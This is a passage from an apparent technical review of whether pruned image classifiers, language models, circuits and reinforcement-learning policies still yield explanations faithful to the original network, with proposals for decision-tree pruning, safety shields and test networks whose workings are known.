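Several studies have examined how pruning affects explanations of image classifiers. Most of these explanations are saliency maps, which rank an image's pixels by their influence on the network's decision. To test a map, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much the network's accuracy or confidence drops. They usually test the pruned network's map on the pruned network itself, so a good result shows that the map describes the pruned network, but not necessarily the original.

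In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize traffic signs and pruned 10% to 20% of the weights or structures, before or after training. On American signs, nearly all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the original when the top-ranked pixels were removed. On German signs, the original's accuracy curves overlapped with those of the pruned networks, so the paper's conclusion that pruning "consistently enhances interpretability" seems too strong.

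The pruned network's lower accuracy could also explain the American result. Pruning after training, without retraining, had reduced accuracy from 97.6% to about 94%, and a weaker network might lose accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed. Removing randomly chosen pixels from each network's input would show how much of the difference comes from the maps.

Suwal and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which Hanxiao Tan removed the neurons that seemed least important, without retraining. The explanations could collapse even when the predictions stayed the same. So even if a pruned policy agreed with the original in every reachable state, a gradient-based explanation of the pruned network might not fit the original.

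Four of the same researchers pruned a network to as much as 70% sparsity in a second study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025). They used the lottery ticket procedure on a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Its accuracy was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed. Faithfulness peaked at about 20% sparsity for one kind of saliency map and between 50% and 70% for another.

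The same study extracted the visual concepts the networks relied on to recognize parachutes. The original's main concepts were brightly coloured canopies and clear sky. From 30% sparsity onwards, water, fabric folds and other textures increasingly appeared alongside the canopies, and at 70% most concepts were mixed or irrelevant. The researchers judged these concepts by eye and describe only one class in detail. But the result suggests that the heavily pruned network recognized parachutes differently from the original, even though its overall accuracy was almost the same. Its saliency maps could still be faithful, since they only had to describe the pruned network.

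### Two comparisons in medical imaging

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, make both comparisons. They trained two kinds of network on chest X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions, and pruned them by four methods at sparsities up to 95%. They compared each pruned network with the original by taking the top 20% of pixels from both networks' maps and dividing the number of shared pixels by the number in at least one of the two sets. Two random selections would score about 0.11. They tested each map against its own network by masking the important regions and measuring the loss of confidence.

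The two measures can produce different results. With a pruning method called GraSP, the maps diverged from the original network's as soon as pruning began. They remained fairly faithful to the pruned network even at high sparsity, so testing only the pruned network would not have revealed the change.

Magnitude pruning left the maps almost identical to the original network's at low sparsity, but both measures collapsed at high sparsity. The maps depend on gradients, and at 95% sparsity at least 99% of the gradients were close to zero. Many neurons were still active, so part of the collapse may be due to the explanation method having too few usable gradients. A different method might still have found which regions mattered.

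SNIP, which scores weights by their effect on the training loss, had the most gradual decline. However, Khalid and colleagues retrained the networks pruned by SNIP and GraSP but not those pruned by magnitude or at random, and they acknowledge that this mixes the effect of retraining with that of the pruning method. SNIP and GraSP also chose which weights to remove before the networks had learned the medical task, so the resulting networks were not pruned copies of the finished classifier. Their similarity to it shows that two networks trained separately from the same general-purpose starting point can attend to similar regions.

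They also found that, under all four pruning methods, accuracy generally fell earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones, which may matter more for safety. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no finding and only 88 of its rarest condition. If pruning affects policies similarly, it would change their actions mainly in rare situations, where agreement weighted by visits is least likely to reveal the change. A simple test would be to compare how often a pruned platelet policy disagrees with the original in frequent states and in rare ones.

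### Language models with missing layers

An explanation's faithfulness can also drop while the model's accuracy holds. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and tested them on eight datasets. Attention layers let a model combine information from different parts of a text. To test an explanation, they deleted the 10% to 50% of input tokens (words or pieces of words) that it ranked highest and averaged the model's loss of confidence. A larger loss counts as better faithfulness.

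The table shows two results for Llama-3, a model with 32 layers.

| Dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 |
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 |
| BoolQ | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 0 | 0.520 | 0.016 |
| TweetEval | 16 | 0.350 | 0.272 |

On BoolQ, removing one layer cut the faithfulness score by more than three quarters without affecting accuracy. Removing three more layers almost restored the score, so the absence of the first layer alone cannot explain the drop. On TweetEval, faithfulness became 17 times as high while accuracy fell almost to the one in three expected from random guessing. The explanations apparently described the model better once it had become nearly useless.

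Pruning also changes the model's confidence, and Tropeano and colleagues note that lower confidence tends to lower the score even if the ranking of the words is just as good. They also compared the top-ranked words before and after pruning. For one model and dataset, the overlap was almost complete after they removed one layer, and in most cases it shrank as they removed more. This comparison is closer to what we need for policies because it relates the pruned model to the original.

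In all these studies, a network's wrong answer doesn't affect the next question, but a policy's mistake can lead to states where its later actions also differ from the original policy's. We therefore can't infer from these studies how much a platelet policy can safely be pruned. They do show that neither unchanged performance nor a faithful explanation of the pruned network guarantees an explanation of the original.

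### Circuits as explanations of the full model

Research on circuits in language models compares the pruned part with the whole more directly. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) use a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces a language model's computations with many features that people may be able to interpret. They keep only the features with the most influence on a task and check how much of the model's behaviour remains.

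One task requires the model to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the correct name. Their faithfulness score is

(L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅)),

where L is the strength of that preference for the circuit C, for the full model M, and for a baseline ∅ with corrupted input. A circuit that recovers the whole preference scores 1.

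With 50 features per prompt, the best average scores were 0.30 for one model and 0.34 for another. With 200 features, they were 0.43 and 0.55. The 50-feature circuit therefore accounts for about a third of the preference on average. The results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 around the average of 0.55.

Smaller circuits were easier to describe. On a code documentation task, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 features brought one model's circuit slightly closer to the original model's predictions but made the feature descriptions less clear. Their clarity score, based on how well another language model could use them to write text that activates the features, fell from 0.765 to 0.637. Pruning a policy until people can read it may similarly make it less faithful to the original.

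Chen and colleagues also found that removing one feature at a time often had no effect, which they attribute to redundancy and compensation. On average, only about 185 features in one model and 255 in the other had a measurable effect when removed alone. The duplicate sensors are a small example of the same problem, which doesn't seem to be limited to artificial cases.

The retrained vehicle recovers all of the original's safety, so their score would not show whether it still explains the original. A high score is better evidence when nobody has retrained the circuit, as here, although the transcoder is itself trained to imitate the model.

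### Deploying the pruned policy

An engineer can avoid much of this problem by deploying the pruned policy instead of the original. The safety measurement and the explanation would then both describe the policy that makes the decisions. It wouldn't matter that the retrained vehicle uses a different sensor from its predecessor, as long as its own sensor is reliable. The original would still matter to someone investigating an accident it had caused, or studying what policies tend to learn through reinforcement learning.

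The deployed policy also has to be readable. After ten rounds of 20% pruning, the first three weight matrices of the platelet network would still contain about 14,300 nonzero weights. A decision tree is easier to follow because each action follows from a few simple tests, such as "is the stock below five?".

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turn neural policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree gives an action, and then prune the trees. Their most elaborate method counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree, tries to remove the least-visited parts in batches, and then runs the policy again. If the reward falls too far, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. It limits both the loss in each step and the total loss.

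Converting the neural network to a tree can change the policy considerably, even before pruning. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned an average reward of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the neural network. It would be a poor explanation of that network, and deploying it would reduce the reward by 44%. For Cart-Pole, the tree earned 488 out of 500 and could be pruned to six leaves without losing performance.

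Reward is a risky criterion for removing parts that the policy rarely uses. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some rarely visited parts are crucial for reward, and they use repeated runs to avoid removing them. But a branch that brakes for a rare obstacle might contribute little to the average reward. COOL-MC only needs a policy's actions, so it should be possible to verify the tree after each cut and judge the cut by the collision probability instead of by reward.

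It is also unclear how well the number of leaves measures readability. Ringer and Tokic point out that people may find a larger tree with familiar features easier to understand than a smaller one, and they leave user studies to future work.

Another possibility is to keep the neural policy and explain the shield that restricts its actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a hierarchy of decision trees. The shield first computes the risk of each action, assuming that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards:

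risk(s, a, h) = Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′, h is the number of remaining steps, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from s′. A state is safe if every action's risk is below a chosen limit, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none are. States where the accident has already happened are called unsafe.

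In the four-state patient example, the two actions at the start have risks of death of 0.14 (a₀) and 0.68. With a limit of 0.15, the start is critical and the shield allows only a₀. That action can lead to state 1, which is dangerous because the only treatment there has a risk of 0.2.

One tree explains which of these categories a state belongs to, and a second explains which actions the shield allows there. In the paper's driving example, a car is four metres from an object. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is below five. If the user asks why the car can't keep its speed, a third tree shows that doing so would lead to a collision within two further steps, even if the car then brakes.

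These trees explain why an action is forbidden, but not what the neural network has learned or why it chooses one allowed action over another. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to know what prevents accidents.

### Networks with known workings

If the goal is still to explain the original network, researchers can test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. Gross suggests using the networks written by language models, because their weights come with notes on what the neurons are for. He proposes disabling a neuron that is supposed to send the taxi to the gas station, then verifying the network again. If the taxi then violates the fuel requirement, he would consider the neuron responsible for meeting it. He does not run this experiment.

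The instructions to the language models include simple building blocks. If a feature f takes only whole-number values, two neurons can test whether it has reached a threshold c:

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c).

The result is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests and become active only if all of them succeed.

Because of this construction, disabling a single neuron could give misleading results. Suppose two neurons together test whether the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel. With a full tank of 10, they produce 7 and 6, and later calculations use the difference, 1. Disabling only the second neuron changes that value to 7, which could disrupt all of those calculations and make the taxi fail for reasons unrelated to the fuel rule. It would be cleaner to disable both neurons, or the later neuron that combines the tests.

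The notes also need checking. 14 of 67 answers from one of the two language models failed a check that the network chose the actions its author intended. Gross's procedure still accepted one network whose actions matched the intended ones in only 7 of 15 test states. Compiling networks may be a better way to get ones whose workings are known. Gross mentions Tracr, a program that translates formal instructions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models, so the role of each part follows from the instructions.

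To test iterative pruning, a researcher could build a taxi network with two independent rules for refuelling, one based on the fuel gauge and the other on the number of completed jobs, each enough to keep the taxi from running out of fuel. The correct explanation would be "fuel or jobs done". The researcher could run the pruning loop many times, with and without retraining, and count how often it finds each rule. If retraining produced a third rule based on the taxi's position, the experiment would show that the method had explained a policy that did not exist before pruning.

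A pruning method that failed on such a simple network would be hard to trust on a trained one. Success would be weaker evidence of how the method works on trained networks, because they may spread each rule over hundreds of neurons that also serve other purposes.
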